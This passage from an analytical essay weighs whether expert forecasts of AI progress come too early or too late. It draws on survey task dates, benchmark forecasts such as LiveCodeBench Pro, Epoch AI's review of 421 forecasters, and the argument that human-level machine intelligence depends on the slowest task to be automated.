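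Much of the pattern comes from the way the survey works, though. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 in the later questionnaires, including any that they thought AI had already achieved. They then fitted curves that start at zero on the day of the survey, so the 50% date always falls after that day. For example, poker's 50% date in the 2016 survey was 2019. Levermore counts poker as achieved, but its date still moved later, because any date calculated from the 2022 answers had to be 2022 or later.

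Nine of Levermore's 32 tasks had a median 50% date no later than the summer of 2022, so those dates could only move later. Grace and colleagues compare 18 tasks, and if many of the nine are among them, it was almost inevitable that a large majority of the dates would move later.

A fair test should count early successes as well as postponements. Someone who expected good Python code in 2026 and saw it by February 2023 was too pessimistic by at least three years. Comparing dates between surveys misses this error, because the later survey still lists a future date for the task. The 0.4% calculation also treats the tasks as independent, when a single change of mood about AI could shift the forecasts for many of them together.

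Some of the postponement was nevertheless real. For folding laundry, the 50% date was early 2022 in the first survey, and the 2023 survey still placed it in the future, though within ten years. The same may be true of other physical tasks. In 2016, the median forecast put the 50% date exactly ten years away for 15 of the 32 tasks, from assembling LEGO to imitating a Taylor Swift song. Careful estimates for such different tasks are unlikely to agree so closely. Many respondents probably used "ten years" to mean "not soon, but I can imagine it". If respondents give that answer in every survey, the forecast date moves a year later every year, regardless of technical progress.

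This habit can't explain why 21 of 32 task dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. It also doesn't fit the HLMI forecast, whose 50% date moved slightly earlier over the six years in which most task dates moved later. The task record is a reason to distrust small changes in the dates, but it doesn't show that researchers always expect progress too soon.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have instead mostly been too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problem set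 from the third quarter of 2025, matching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. It added that later scores may be lower than 33% because the benchmark's problems change over time, although the answer to the forecasting question can no longer fall below that figure. The panelists also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

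The problem set was also very small, with only 15 problems according to a reader's comment on the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Before that, four models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. The gap between the 14% forecast and the result is therefore about three problems. A system that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 by luck about one time in twenty. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true gap could be much smaller than 19 points.

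The institute had found the same kind of error in an earlier group. It held a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants in 2022, and by mid-2025 it could score 38 of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI scores on three benchmarks, which covered competition mathematics, exam questions from many subjects, and comprehension of long texts. Across all topics in the tournament, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well. General forecasting skill therefore doesn't seem to have been enough to predict how fast the benchmark scores would rise.

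Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. People with short timelines predicted benchmark results more accurately.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
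| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The forecasters signed up through the newsletter and social-media posts of a group that follows AI closely. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, but they are not a sample of machine-learning researchers, and their forecasts covered only about a year. Their success shows that a forecaster in early 2025 could have predicted much of the year's progress, so the panel's later underestimate was probably avoidable.

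### From benchmarks to every human task

It is tempting to conclude that experts who expect benchmark scores to rise too slowly must also expect HLMI too late. But HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last remaining task. If *T*ᵢ is the year in which they can do task *i* better and more cheaply than people, then

$$T_{\text{HLMI}}=\max_i T_i$$

Suppose a researcher expects machines to master programming in five years, mathematics in ten and skilled physical work in thirty. If programming and mathematics take half as long as she expected and physical work takes thirty years, her HLMI forecast was right even though she was badly wrong about two of the three areas. If physical work instead takes forty years, her HLMI forecast was too early, although she underestimated progress on every benchmark in programming and mathematics.

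Levermore's results partly fit this second case, because the 2016 respondents were too pessimistic about language and coding and too optimistic about robotics. Averaging these errors hides the robotics error, which matters more for HLMI. Faster progress in programming could still bring the date forward if AI speeds up research in other areas, including robotics, but benchmark scores don't establish that it will.

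Benchmarks also over-represent work at which AI is easiest to improve, because developers can train their systems on tasks that are clearly described and easy to score. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. It also describes RE-Bench problems as unusually "clean", with quick feedback and little happening in parallel, and warns that a high score wouldn't mean machines could do AI research unaided.

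Changes to the tests also make it hard to turn a trend in scores into a date. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record for 62 selected AI systems and found that only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a measurement of the length of task they could complete. A single testing programme had produced 52 of the 71 main measurements, so errors in its methods could affect most of the apparent trend. RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, adds that leading benchmarks often reach their maximum useful score within two years, and that too few forecasts have known outcomes to show which forecasters are well calibrated.

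There is little evidence on whether accuracy over a year or two predicts accuracy over longer periods. Levermore looked for some and found none either way. Grace and colleagues cite research in which subject-matter experts forecast poorly, and other research in which the average of many inaccurate guesses was close to the truth.

The benchmark errors should still move a reader slightly towards earlier dates. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that experts underestimate AI progress in general and that they underestimate only benchmarks, if anything. Under the first hypothesis, she would expect a result like the one on LiveCodeBench Pro 80% of the time, and under the second, 60% of the time. Seeing it raises her confidence in general underestimation to

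$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.6}\approx 57\%$$

The increase is small because both hypotheses predict the result fairly well. Evidence from outside benchmarks, such as AI companies' revenue, could distinguish between them better. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's review expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Their starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that correcting it would have raised a typical optimistic forecast only to about $19 billion. Customers evidently found AI more useful than even people with short timelines had predicted.

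Revenue can also grow quickly while AI does only part of most jobs, so it is weak evidence about the tasks AI will take longest to learn. A robot that wired a house or folded laundry years before researchers expected would be much stronger evidence that their HLMI forecasts are too late, because the 2016 forecasts were too optimistic about physical work.
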